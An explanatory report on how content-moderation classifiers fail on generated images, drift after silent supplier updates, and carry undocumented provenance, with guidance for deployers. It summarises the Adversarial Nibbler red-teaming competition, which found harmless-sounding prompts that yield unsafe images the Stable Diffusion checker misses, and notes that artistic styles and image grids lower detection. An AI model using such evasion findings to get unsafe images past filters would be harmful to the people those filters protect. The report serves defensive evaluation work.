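Qu and colleagues did this for UnsafeBench, the labelled collection described earlier. They started with 158 search terms based on the 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy at the time: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. They used the terms to search LAION-5B and Lexica, a public gallery of generated pictures that come mostly from Stable Diffusion. They then discarded the pictures they couldn't judge, which left 5,060 from LAION-5B and 5,086 from Lexica. They treat all the LAION-5B pictures as real-world, although a web collection contains drawings and paintings as well as photographs.

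They then ran eight classifiers on both halves: five dedicated safety classifiers and three general vision-language models. Seven of the eight cover sexual content. These are their F1 scores for it:

| Classifier | Learned about unsafe images from | LAION-5B | Lexica (generated) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | No known training of its own; relies on CLIP | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
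| LAION's NSFW Detector | Real-world images | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | Real-world images | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| GPT-4V | General training | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | General training | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| LLaVA | General training | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

F1 combines both kinds of error, so the table doesn't show whether the classifiers missed more pictures or wrongly flagged more. If precision and recall were equal, the Stable Diffusion checker's fall from 0.833 to 0.727 would mean its miss rate rose from about 17% to 27%.

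The ranking changed too. The Stable Diffusion checker did much better than MultiHeaded on the LAION-5B images but much worse on the generated ones. A deployer that used the LAION-5B scores to choose between them for an image generator would have picked the worse one.

Most of these results are now out of date, because GPT-4V and the versions of Stable Diffusion that generated Lexica's images are several generations old. But deployers can still get the Stable Diffusion checker and LAION's detector through other companies' software, so those two rows still matter.

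### Is the difference really about where the images came from?

The two halves of UnsafeBench differ in more than origin. The same search term can bring up a news photograph in one collection and a fantasy painting in the other, and the results for other categories suggest that such differences matter a lot. Here are the F1 scores of Q16, which learned only from real-world images, and GPT-4V:

| Category | Q16, LAION-5B | Q16, Lexica | GPT-4V, LAION-5B | GPT-4V, Lexica |
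|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.762 | 0.384 | 0.827 | 0.422 |
| Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Political | 0.271 | 0.597 | 0.605 | 0.909 |
| Health | 0.144 | 0.615 | 0.405 | 0.621 |

In each of these five categories, the performance of every classifier that covers it changed in the same direction, regardless of its training data. If unfamiliarity with generated images were the main cause, Q16 shouldn't have done four times as well on generated health-related images as on real ones. A more likely explanation is that the generated images of deception and hate were harder to judge or less often unsafe, and that those in the other three categories were easier to judge or more often unsafe.

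The share of unsafe images affects F1 even if the classifier behaves identically. About 36% of the LAION-5B images were unsafe, compared with 44% of the generated images from Lexica. A classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would score 0.81 on the LAION-5B half and 0.83 on the Lexica half. The overall difference in shares therefore slightly raises F1 on generated images and can't explain a fall, but the shares within a single category may differ by more than the overall shares do.

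The labels are also not fully reliable. The annotators' agreement was moderate and almost the same for both halves, so disagreement probably lowered the scores on both. But they discarded 29% of the generated images, compared with 13% of those from LAION-5B. If the discarded images were also hard for software to classify, the published scores overstate how well the classifiers would work on generated images in deployment, where the deployer has to decide about such images.

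Using images from Lexica may also have made the Stable Diffusion checker look worse than it is. If people generated some of those images with the checker turned on, it would already have replaced the ones it flagged with black squares. The sexual images that reached the gallery would then include a disproportionate number that the checker had missed.

The results for sexual content are still the best evidence of a real shift, because some classifiers improved and others got worse on the same pictures. Harder pictures or a different share of unsafe ones would tend to affect all the classifiers in the same way. But LLaVA, which had no special training on unsafe generated images, improved even more than MultiHeaded, so whether a classifier was trained on photographs or generated images can't fully explain the results.

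The wording of the prompt affected GPT-4V's F1 score more than the origin of the images did. Across all categories, the score was 0.712 on LAION-5B and 0.707 on Lexica. With a one-line prompt, it was 0.61, and with prompts that included the definitions, it was up to 0.71.

### Oil paintings and grids

To understand the errors, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by content and looked at a typical image from each group. Many of the generated images showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, and many were grids of four or nine small pictures.

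The team then tested whether these features caused the errors. It took 40 unsafe real-world images that the classifiers had recognised correctly, 20 sexual and 20 violent, and made nine variants of each. Six variants came from Stable Diffusion, which redrew the image "in the style of oil painting" at increasing strengths. The other three were grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 smaller images. The annotators threw out cases where redrawing had changed the content, leaving 17 originals and 153 variants.

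NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally classified fewer variants correctly as the style became stronger and the grids became finer. Finer grids are harder because a classifier that shrinks every picture to 299 by 299 pixels, as the InceptionV3 model does, has only about 75 by 75 pixels for each part of a 4 × 4 grid.

The test is too small and one-sided to settle the question. The classifiers had got all the original images right, so any edit could lower the score but not raise it. A fairer test would have included images that the classifiers had got wrong, and a third kind of edit, unrelated to style or layout, to measure how much editing alone lowers the score. All the originals were also unsafe, so the test can't show whether a painted style produces more false positives.

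Even if style is the cause, it isn't unique to generated images. A photograph of a painted nude would probably cause the same trouble. Qu and colleagues also note that it is an open question whether unsafe content in an artistic style is still unsafe. Their annotators ignored style, but a supplier might want its classifier to pass a painted nude, so some of the "misses" could reflect a different rule. The greeting-card company from earlier sells illustrations, so it would have to choose its own rule before it could count its misses.

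### Why the Stable Diffusion checker caught only 40%

The Stable Diffusion checker did much worse in another test. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find harmless-sounding prompts that produce unsafe images. Participants used DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted 1,518 pairs of prompt and image. Five professional raters judged each pair. The checker flagged only 40% of the images the raters considered unsafe, and about 4% of the safe ones.

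The checker screens mainly for sexual content, so it can't be expected to catch violence or hate symbols, but this narrow scope explains less than half of its misses. About 1,070 of the images were unsafe, and at least three raters labelled 769 images as sexually explicit. A checker that caught all the sexual images and nothing else would have had a recall of about 72%. This one correctly flagged about 428 images, a recall of about 40%. Even if all 428 were sexual, it missed at least 341 of the 769 sexually explicit images, or 44%.

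The organisers also ran seven proprietary image classifiers on the same images, and these did much better than the Stable Diffusion checker. An image counted as flagged if any of the seven scored it above 0.5. Together they caught 99.5% of the images that at least two raters had labelled sexual, but only 59% of the violent ones. The Stable Diffusion checker's poor results on sexual images were therefore due to the checker, not to the images being generated.

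The 40% figure can't be compared with a figure for photographs, because the competition included no photographs. It probably also understates the checker's recall in ordinary use, because participants submitted only pictures they thought had gone wrong, and the generators had some safety filtering, which may have removed the easiest cases before anyone saw them.

### Newer generators

Tests from 2026 cover newer generators and classifiers but also lack matching photographs, so they can show how often a classifier fails on generated images but not whether it fails more often than on photographs. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content in a large set of generated images.

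*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion checker matched the labels on 59.0% of the images. A classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project, apparently the one Qu and colleagues call MultiHeaded, matched on 73.5%, and a "Moderation API", probably OpenAI's, on 89.2%. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't separate misses from false positives, and the checker's narrow scope again lowers its score.

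*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026) describes a more detailed test. The team made images with five generators, using both ordinary news captions and prompts for harmful content. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images, and each image received at least four ratings. The team ran three moderation systems on the sample with a threshold of 0.5. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a system gives a random unsafe image a higher score than a random safe one, so a ranking score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

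| | Precision | Recall | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexual content** | | | |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 98.2% | 30.4% | 0.92 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7% | 70.7% | 0.83 |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 10.0% | 20.1% | 0.50 |
| **Violence and gore** | | | |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 93.4% | 68.6% | 0.94 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 93.7% | 63.4% | 0.81 |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 59.3% | 37.2% | 0.79 |

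OpenAI's service missed about seven in ten sexual images, but its ranking score was high, so a deployer could catch many more by lowering the threshold. The team also counted mildly sexual images as unsafe, which OpenAI may not intend to flag.

The service's recall for hate speech was only 4.3%, but this isn't evidence of distribution shift because OpenAI's endpoint doesn't check images for hate at all, as explained earlier. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that the systems struggle with generated images because they learned mainly from real-world ones. This remains a guess because the study has no photographs for comparison.

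Their figures suggest that OpenAI's service catches a much larger share of unsafe images from some generators than from others. When the prompt asked for sexual content, people judged 66% of the sampled images from FLUX.1-dev unsafe, but the service flagged only 10.4% of that generator's images in the full collection. For AbsoluteReality, a community-made version of Stable Diffusion, the figures were 54% and 45.8%. If the sample was typical and nearly all the flags were right, the service caught about one in six of the unsafe images from FLUX.1-dev and about five in six from AbsoluteReality.

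This estimate is rough because people rated only 50 such images from each generator. AbsoluteReality's images may also have been more explicit and so easier to recognise. But an unfamiliar artistic style is unlikely to explain the difference, because the service seems to have done worst on the images that looked most like photographs. FLUX.1-dev produced the most realistic harmful images of the five generators, while people rated about three-quarters of AbsoluteReality's images as clearly unrealistic.

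### Video and edited photographs

For video, the one direct comparison found no general drop in accuracy on generated clips. *SafeWatch* (2024) tested eight models on real and generated clips in the same six categories. Seven had slightly higher average accuracy on the generated clips. GPT-4o, for example, scored 43.4% on real clips and 44.8% on generated ones. The project's own model was the exception, scoring 72.6% on real clips and 72.0% on generated ones.

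The paper says this model did 18% worse on generated video, but its published averages don't support that. An 18-point gap appears only in the abuse category, where accuracy fell from 71.3% to 53.3%. The paper's explanation is that the generators depicted abuse poorly, the same problem Stöckl had with ferrets.

AI models labelled most of the SafeWatch clips, and people checked only samples. In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) reviewed some of the training clips and reported extensive labelling errors. For their own video classifier, they used an automatic filter that kept 48,000 of the roughly 130,000 publicly available clips. If the test clips have similar errors, those errors could hide a difference between generated and real video.

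Edited photographs are part photograph and part generated image. The oil-painting test by Qu and colleagues provides limited evidence about them, since it used Stable Diffusion to change part of the appearance of real-world images. The classifiers handled light edits better than heavy ones. But every original was already unsafe, so the test doesn't cover edits that turn a harmless photograph into a sexual one. That gap should worry any deployer that lets users upload pictures of other people.

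### Does retraining close the gap?

Retraining a classifier on generated images helps, but it may then do worse on photographs than on generated images. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, did better on those than on the LAION-5B images. A product that checks both user uploads and its own generated images needs a classifier trained on both photographs and generated images.

Qu and colleagues built a classifier, PerspectiveVision, by retraining LLaVA on four-fifths of UnsafeBench. Its F1 score was 0.844 on the remaining fifth, but only 0.675 on 800 images from several generators that another project had collected. This drop doesn't by itself show that PerspectiveVision failed to cope with new generators. GPT-4V, which the team hadn't retrained, also fell, from 0.717 to 0.577, so the 800 images were probably harder or labeled differently. PerspectiveVision's lead over GPT-4V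 shrank only from 0.127 to 0.098, so most of the benefit of retraining carried over.

The team attributes the benefit to the generated images in the training data. It doesn't report a version trained on the LAION-5B images alone, so some of the benefit may come from having more labelled examples.

A small network on top of CLIP scored highest on UnsafeBench's own test images, at 0.859. But on SMID, an outside collection of real-world images, it scored 0.365, compared with 0.557 for PerspectiveVision and 0.532 for GPT-4V.

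Some suppliers now train their classifiers on generated images from the start. Google built ShieldGemma 2 for both generated and real-world images. According to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the training data included about 10,000 images from Google's Imagen generator for each of three policies (sexual, dangerous and violent content), plus 120,000 images from the web. Google's Gemini model labelled the images.

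On Google's own generated test images, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 score of 0.886 for sexual content. On a part of UnsafeBench that Google had relabelled to match its policies, with both real-world and generated images, the score was 0.642. Three other models, which hadn't learned from Google's generated images, also did much worse on UnsafeBench:

| F1 score, sexual content | Google's generated images | Relabelled UnsafeBench | Change |
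|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.886 | 0.642 | −0.244 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.803 | 0.571 | −0.232 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.825 | 0.504 | −0.321 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.800 | 0.421 | −0.379 |

Most of ShieldGemma 2's drop in F1 therefore comes from changes in the test rather than from overfitting to Imagen's images. For example, the relabelling left fewer unsafe images, which lowers F1 by itself. ShieldGemma 2 still had the highest score on both tests.

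The October 2026 result is harder to reconcile with this. ShieldGemma's precision and recall in that test give an F1 score of about 0.13 for sexual content. Google's policy covers only explicit material, so the model should pass some images that the raters called mildly sexual. But a ranking score of 0.50 means that it separated sexual images from the rest no better than chance. Because the model does well elsewhere, a fault in the test set-up is at least as plausible an explanation as its unfamiliarity with the five image generators.

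None of these studies followed a retrained classifier through several new generators, so they don't show how often to retrain. The differences between FLUX.1-dev and AbsoluteReality are a good reason to retest the classifier whenever the generator changes, even if the supplier has already trained it on generated images. If the classifier still scores unsafe images higher than safe ones, a new threshold may be enough. If its scores no longer separate the two, the deployer needs new training examples or a different classifier.

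A deployer could also use separate classifiers for photographs and generated images. It knows which pictures its own generator made but would need detection software to sort users' uploads, and that software can also suffer from distribution shift. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that SPAI, a detector of generated images, gave safe generated pictures an average score of 87.6% and the most extreme ones 79.9%. After further training on social-media pictures, including explicit ones, the average rose to 97.3% for the most extreme pictures but fell to 81.4% for the safe ones.

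## What happens when the supplier changes or withdraws the model?

A supplier can replace a hosted classifier without changing anything on the deployer's side, so a deployer who tests the classifier carefully and chooses a good threshold may still be using a different one a month later. The best-documented example is Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw retrained it repeatedly without announcing every update, and will close it on 31 December 2026.

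Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Some of its users used its scores to automate decisions. The New York Times had a tool that approved the comments most likely to pass human review, and the gaming platform FACEIT used the scores to warn or ban players. A change in the scores would change which comments appeared and which players were banned.

### The same text, scored twice

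Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how far the scores had moved. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators had scored everything with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same text to Perspective again in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%. (The paper's text gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

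Some of the change was clearly an improvement. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose for several prompts with unusual swear words, in one case from 0.11 to 0.89. But these examples come from a list of the largest changes, and nobody relabelled the rest, so we don't know how many of the roughly 10,000 lost flags had been correct.

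The 46% drop probably overstates what an ordinary website would have seen. The collection takes a quarter of its sentences from each quarter of the old Perspective scale, so it contains far more high-scoring text than normal traffic does. That text includes many sentences that the old model mistakenly scored too high, and a better model will score them lower.

About 47% of the prompts that the old model scored above 0.5 fell below that threshold with the new model, while 0.3% of those below it rose above it. If the same rates applied to a site where the old model flagged 100 of every 10,000 comments, the new model would remove 47 of those flags and add about 30, leaving 83. The site's staff might attribute the 17% fall to a quiet week, although more than a third of the 83 flags would be on comments that the old model had passed.

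The effect also depends on the threshold. The number of whole sentences scoring at least 0.5 halved, but the number scoring at least 0.75 fell by almost four-fifths, from about 25,000 to 5,228. On this collection, a deployer using a threshold of 0.75 would have lost a larger share of its flags than one using 0.5.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that had used Perspective to rank them by toxicity. The benchmark was less than six months old, and the models' answers hadn't changed. Thirteen models got a different result, which led to 24 changes of rank, so at least 11 models moved only because other models' results had changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. A company choosing a chatbot from the original ranking would have been comparing scores from different versions of Perspective.

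Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcements but told users it couldn't notify them of every update. Users also had no way to request an earlier version.

### Why a better model can break a working product

In an invented example, a supplier retrains its classifier to stop flagging harmless text about gay people. Before the update, harmless comments containing the word "gay" scored about 0.60 and hostile ones about 0.80. Afterwards, the harmless ones score 0.10 and the hostile ones 0.45. The gap has grown from 0.20 to 0.35, so the new model is better at telling them apart. But a deployer with a fixed threshold of 0.5 has gone from flagging both kinds to flagging neither. A threshold of 0.3 would now work well, but the deployer may not know that it needs to change the threshold.

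Deployers also build workarounds for a classifier's known faults. A forum with many false flags might have set its software to ignore flags on comments containing "gay". Once the update fixes the false flags, this exemption is no longer needed, but it still lets hostile comments through.

An update can also change the labels. In 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) moved its Rekognition image and video moderation from version 6.1 to version 7, adding 26 labels and a third level of categories (AWS, 2024). According to AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, the top-level category "Suggestive" became two categories with different names, and explosions moved from "Visually Disturbing" to "Violence". Code that blocked anything labelled "Suggestive" would still run without an error, but it would let swimwear pictures through because the new results no longer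 contain that label.

It can be hard to tell whether the supplier has changed anything. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, reported that Microsoft's Azure filter had blocked a prompt containing incident reports for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently with the same settings. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that the filter had no public change log.

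In Microsoft Q&A's *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a developer reported that the filter's violence rating for news requests had dropped from "high" to "low", and couldn't tell whether the filter had improved or broken. Microsoft's staff resolved the case by recommending filter settings, so the case doesn't establish that the model had changed.

### What suppliers promise

OpenAI and Mistral let deployers choose between a fixed version and a moving one. Amazon's documented updates left them much less choice.

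| | OpenAI moderation | Mistral moderation | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | One dated snapshot | Full version number | A temporary stay on the old version for video customers in 2024 |
| What changes automatically | The model behind the "latest" alias | The model behind the "latest" alias | The service itself |
| Notice | Normally six months before a generally available model closes | Six months before a generally available model closes | None for the 2023 update; video customers had until 13 May 2024 for version 7 |
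| Record of changes | A public list of retirements | Public version and retirement notices | Public announcements, and a version number in some results |

OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists one snapshot, dated 26 September 2024. The notice period is less certain than the table suggests, because the policy doesn't specify which period applies to moderation models. OpenAI also reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, and its retirement list shows only three months' notice for GPT-4o, a general language model.

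Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* rules out silent updates to generally available models, but an alias switches to the next model automatically. When Mistral replaced its moderation model in 2026, it split "Dangerous and Criminal Content" into two categories. Mistral also ties each deployer's threshold settings to a model version, so a deployer that moves to the new model has to update them. This gives the deployer a reason to review the thresholds, although it could still copy the old numbers.

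Amazon gave customers less time in 2023. *Amazon Rekognition improves accuracy of content moderation for images and videos* (2023) announced an improved model on the day it took effect. For version 7, video customers could ask to keep the old model until 10 June 2024, but AWS moved everyone else to the new one automatically from 13 May.

### Pin the version or follow the alias?

If a deployer pins a snapshot, the deployer's threshold keeps the same meaning until the supplier withdraws the model. But slurs and coded insults change, so a pinned model may gradually miss more abuse even though its scores for old text stay the same. OpenAI updated the information sheet for its snapshot in June 2026, but the sheet's test results still date from September 2024 and cover no newer datasets.

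A deployer who uses a model alias gets improvements without any work, but doesn't choose when they arrive. OpenAI said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that scores would be much more consistent across future models, but it still warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration.

Pinning is usually the better choice for a live product, as long as the deployer also tests the alias and switches when a new model does better. With OpenAI, pinning currently seems to have no downside, because the alias and the only listed snapshot should lead to the same model. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) correctly notes that the model behind OpenAI's alias may change, but overlooks the snapshot when it criticises OpenAI for offering only a single alias.

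Suppliers could make the choice easier by running old and new models at the same time. Google Cloud's *Service announcements* describes how it did this for a text-recognition model in 2021. Customers had 90 days to test the new model before it became the default, and could then use the old one for another 90 days. Google also warned them that the distribution of confidence scores would change.

Pinning a model version doesn't protect a deployer from its withdrawal. OpenAI's older text moderation models had an alias ending in "stable", but OpenAI ended access to those models on 27 October 2025, about six months after announcing their retirement. A module for the website software Drupal still relied on them. According to Drupal (2025), a developer proposed a fix on 4 December, 38 days after access ended.

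### When the service closes

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure of Perspective to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone toxicity tool. Jigsaw isn't offering direct migration support. It also stopped accepting requests for higher usage limits after February 2026, which restricts how much old text a deployer can score before Perspective closes.

A few users have described what they are doing instead:

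- Discourse, which makes forum software, contacted customers who used its Perspective plugin and directed them to its own AI workflows. One forum owner had found an earlier Google language model inadequate for their community and had no other toxicity tool.
- Drupal lists its Perspective module as unsupported and obsolete.
- OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers and was a Perspective user in 2021, now has its own models for harm and hate speech. OpenWeb's *May 2026* (2026) release notes don't mention Perspective, so it isn't clear when or whether it stopped using the service.

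None of these accounts compares error rates before and after the move.

Some deployers may not notice the closure. An older comment plugin from the Coral Project rejects comments that score above a default threshold of 0.8, but skips the toxicity check if Perspective doesn't answer within 300 milliseconds. If a site still uses this plugin in January 2027, its comments could start appearing unchecked, depending on how the plugin handles a closed service. A deployer can test for this in advance by blocking the connection to the classifier and posting a test comment. Mistral's guardrail settings can be set to block content when the check fails, which is safer but would also stop harmless posts.

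### Why the new 0.5 isn't the old 0.5

The old threshold may not suit the replacement model. Most replacements also return scores between 0 and 1, but the same score can mean different things in the two models.

A GitHub user quotes Perspective's documentation as saying that a toxicity score of 0.8 means eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues point out in the same 2026 paper that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, which real traffic almost never is. OpenAI describes its scores as the probability that content violates its policies. A rude but permitted comment could therefore score 0.8 on Perspective and close to 0 on OpenAI's service, even if both models were working as intended.

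The categories also differ. Perspective's main category is "toxicity", which covers rude comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. OpenAI has no such category, so a deployer has to decide which of its 13 categories should replace "toxicity" before setting any threshold. Results for long comments also differ, because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters and could have missed insults at the end for years.

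### Detecting a change with a control set

A control set is a fixed collection of items that a deployer rescores regularly. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend one for public benchmarks, and deployers can use the same method for a product. Since the items stay the same, a lasting change in their scores must come from the classifier or the software around it.

The deployer starts by collecting a set of about 500 items. If an update changes the verdict on 1% of similar items, a set of 500 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one whose verdict changes, while a set of 50 has about a 40% chance. The set needs clear examples of safe and unsafe content in each category the product uses, as well as harmless text about different groups of people. It should also include many items that score close to the threshold, because small changes affect those verdicts first.

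For each item in the control set, the deployer saves every score, the verdict, the date and, if the service reports it, the model version. Some Rekognition results include the version, according to AWS's *MediaAnalysisModelVersions* page. The deployer should also turn off data storage where the supplier allows it. Otherwise, the supplier could train a later model on the control set, and that model would do better on the set than on other text.

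The deployer then schedules the rescoring. Daily runs are sensible for an alias, and 500 items would use a tenth of the 5,000 requests a day that OpenAI's free tier allows. A deployer with a pinned snapshot can check it weekly and run the same items through the alias to get early warning of a new model. A script can also check OpenAI's model list for shutdown dates.

The deployer then needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. It should first score the set several times in a day and record how much the results vary. Donoher's prompt got different verdicts under the same settings, so one changed verdict may not mean the model has changed. A reasonable starting rule would be to investigate if more than five of the 500 verdicts change, or if a category's average score moves by more than its usual variation. A missing or unfamiliar label should always trigger the alarm.

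The rule should count changed verdicts, not the total number of flags. If an update removes 15 flags and adds 15 others, the total stays the same.

When the alarm goes off, the deployer can return to a pinned version if there is one. If not, it can send more borderline items to human reviewers until it has set a new threshold. If flags on real traffic fall but the control scores stay the same, the cause is more likely a change in what users post or a fault elsewhere in the product.

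A control set can't show that a classifier is out of date, because it contains no new slang. The deployer needs freshly labelled content to check for that.

### Moving to a new threshold

Before a planned change, the deployer should run the old and new models on the same live traffic, while the product acts only on the old model's results. OpenAI similarly advises developers to run representative requests through both models before switching. Staff can then label some of the items on which the models disagree, including those that only the old model flagged. They should also label a random sample, because both models may miss the same things.

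To choose the threshold, the deployer needs labelled items that it didn't select with the old classifier. If they all came from the old review queue, the old classifier would appear to have 100% recall, because it flagged every unsafe item in the queue.

In this invented example, a forum runs both classifiers on 1,000 labelled comments, 200 of them unsafe. It receives 100,000 comments a day, of which 1% are unsafe. The last two columns apply the test results to that traffic.

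| Classifier and threshold | Unsafe comments flagged (of 200) | Safe comments flagged (of 800) | Flags a day | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 5,750 | 200 |
| New, 0.5 | 110 | 4 | 1,045 | 450 |
| New, 0.3 | 162 | 20 | 3,285 | 190 |
| New, 0.2 | 180 | 48 | 6,840 | 100 |

If the forum keeps the threshold at 0.5, more than twice as many unsafe comments will get through. Reviewers never see those comments, so the change will look like a success. Flags will fall by 82% and precision will rise from 14% to 53%, so reviewers will waste much less time.

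At a threshold of 0.3, the new classifier catches about as many unsafe comments as the old one and wrongly flags half as many safe ones. At 0.2, it halves the misses but gives reviewers about 1,100 more comments a day than before. The forum could reasonably choose either, depending on how many reviewers it has and how much harm a missed comment does.

The forum should check its choice on a second set of labelled comments, because a threshold usually looks slightly better on the data used to choose it. The estimates are also rough, since with 162 of 200 unsafe comments flagged, the true recall could easily be anywhere from 75% to 86%. If the product has separate thresholds for warning a user and alerting a moderator, as the Discourse plugin does, the forum has to reset both.

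A deployer with no labelled comments can temporarily set the threshold so that the new classifier flags as many comments a day as the old one. In the example, that threshold would be between 0.2 and 0.3. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady but doesn't show whether the new flags are correct.

Perspective's users have to collect the old scores for any such comparison before the service closes. After that, they could still use Hartmann and colleagues' archive of scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. The archive contains only scores and record identifiers, so a deployer would have to get the text from the original datasets, and that text may not resemble the comments its own users write.

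## Can a deployer establish where a borrowed model came from?

Usually only in part. Downloading a classifier protects a deployer from the silent updates of a hosted service, but the deployer still has to find out what it downloaded. There are four things to establish:

- what data and labels the supplier used to make the model
- whether the file in use is the one the supplier published
- what the model inherited from its base model
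- what the licence permits

A clear answer on one point doesn't settle the others. For example, a deployer may have an exact copy of a classifier whose training data nobody recorded. Information about LAION's NSFW Detector, the small network on top of CLIP described earlier, is incomplete on all four points.

### What LAION trained its detector on

In their 2024 audit, Leu and colleagues couldn't find out how LAION chose the detector's roughly 242,000 training images. LAION's own paper, *LAION-5B*, describes a method, but for a set of about 682,000 images. LAION searched an earlier collection, LAION-400M, for pictures whose CLIP embeddings were close to keywords for five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" and "sexy". It then added some art and anime pictures. The "porn", "hentai" and "sexy" categories, about 40% of the images, counted as NSFW.

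It isn't clear which number is right. The paper describes the 682,000 images as training data for the CLIP-based detector, but then reports training another type of network on them. *DataComp* (2023), which reused the detector to filter its own dataset, gives 682,000. A copy of a training script on Hugging Face loads the same five categories but doesn't show how many images they contain. LAION may have trained several versions on different amounts of data.

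Later papers can make an uncertain history look settled. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) also traces the detector to LAION-5B, but its description comes from Leu and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The labels probably matter more than the number of images. LAION says it checked its test images by hand, but most of the training labels came from the keyword search. If CLIP placed a picture close to "sexy", the picture became an example of NSFW content. CLIP's associations therefore influenced what the detector learned. If CLIP associates that word mainly with women, including clothed women, this could be one reason the detector wrongly flags women much more often than men. Checking this would require the list of pictures that LAION selected.

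*LAION-5B* also gives mixed advice on using its safety tags. It warns against relying on them to create a "production-ready" set of images, but elsewhere it says that the tags remove almost all unsafe search results, and that this gives confidence in training an image generator on the data.

### Is NVIDIA's copy the model in the audit?

NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data, has included the detector since at least version 24.09. It is still in version 26.02, which NVIDIA released in February 2026, and in the documentation for 26.04.

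This is very probably the detector Leu and colleagues audited. Both versions use the same CLIP encoder and return one score. The model's name in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw* is "laion/clip-autokeras-binary-nsfw", which matches a file in *CLIP-based-NSFW-Detector*, a user's copy on Hugging Face of LAION's repository. The sizes also fit. The layers NVIDIA lists contain about 214,000 weights, or 0.86 MB at four bytes each. In the audit, the detector was 0.80 MB larger than the Stable Diffusion checker, which uses the same CLIP encoder and adds only a short list of concepts.

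NVIDIA's weights are less certain to be identical to LAION's. *DataComp* retrained the detector on what it describes as the same data, and its version has the same structure as NVIDIA's, with a normalisation step followed by four layers. (Leu and colleagues count three layers, perhaps because they leave out the last.) Retraining raised accuracy on a test set from 96.1% to 97.4%, so the original and retrained versions don't always give the same verdict. NVIDIA downloads its weights from LAION's repository, so they are probably LAION's, but its documentation doesn't rule out a retrained version.

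A deployer could test whether the two files contain the same weights by running both on the same few hundred embeddings. If the scores agreed to several decimal places, the weights would almost certainly be the same.

File size would be a poor check of a model's origin. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* gives the download size as about 20 MB, but the layers it lists need less than 1 MB. The copy of LAION's repository contains a 22.2 MB detector, but its file name suggests it works with a different CLIP encoder. The 20 MB figure is probably a documentation error.

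NVIDIA links to LAION's repository, but its pages on the filter don't give the training data, error rates or licence. They also don't mention the 2024 audit, which had been public for about 20 months when version 26.02 came out. The filter's default threshold is 0.5, lower than the 0.7 used in the audit, so if the weights are the same, it would wrongly flag at least as many pictures of women as the audit found.

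NVIDIA documents its own models more fully than it documents the borrowed detector. For one of its guard models, it lists detailed training settings, including the learning rate. A deployer that gets both the guard model and the detector from NVIDIA might expect equally detailed documentation for each.

### A known file with unknown contents

Deployers of the Stable Diffusion checker can confirm that they all have the same file, but they can't tell from it which concepts are forbidden, who chose them or why. Stöckl called the filter "obfuscated and poorly documented" in 2022.

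Copying the checker to another site also copies the gaps in its documentation. Replicate hosts a user-uploaded version, *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, whose model card still lists the developer and licence as "More information needed".

### What a classifier inherits

A classifier can inherit faults from the model it is built on. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) tested what CLIP associates with particular words by adjusting images until their CLIP embeddings matched that of a text prompt. When the prompt was one actress's name, the Stable Diffusion checker flagged 94 of the 100 resulting images as NSFW. Celebrity names led to fewer flagged images with a CLIP model trained on about two billion of LAION's images, but the number rose again with one trained on LAION-400M. The associations therefore seem to depend on the training data, which OpenAI hasn't published for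 its own CLIP.

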